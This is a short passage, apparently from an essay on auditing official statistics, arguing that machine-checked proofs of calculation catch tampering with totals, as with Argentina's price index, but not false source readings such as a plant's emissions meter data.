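| Emissions report | The average follows from the meter's readings | Whether the meter was accurate |

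Checking the calculation would still have prevented some of the frauds in earlier cases. If Argentina's statistics office had been required to publish a proof that its index followed from the collected prices, nobody could have lowered the index afterwards without also changing the prices on file. Collectors could guard against that by publishing a digital fingerprint of each day's prices, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the data. At Berkshire, however, a proof would only have confirmed that the plant's software had correctly processed false readings.

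Overseers could therefore leave more of the arithmetic to machines and send their inspectors to check the original entries. With crime figures, for example, a machine can prove that the published total matches the complaints on file, but not that the police recorded every complaint, so people would still have to check that. A survey of victims can find unrecorded complaints, provided that neither the police nor their AI systems choose whom to ask.
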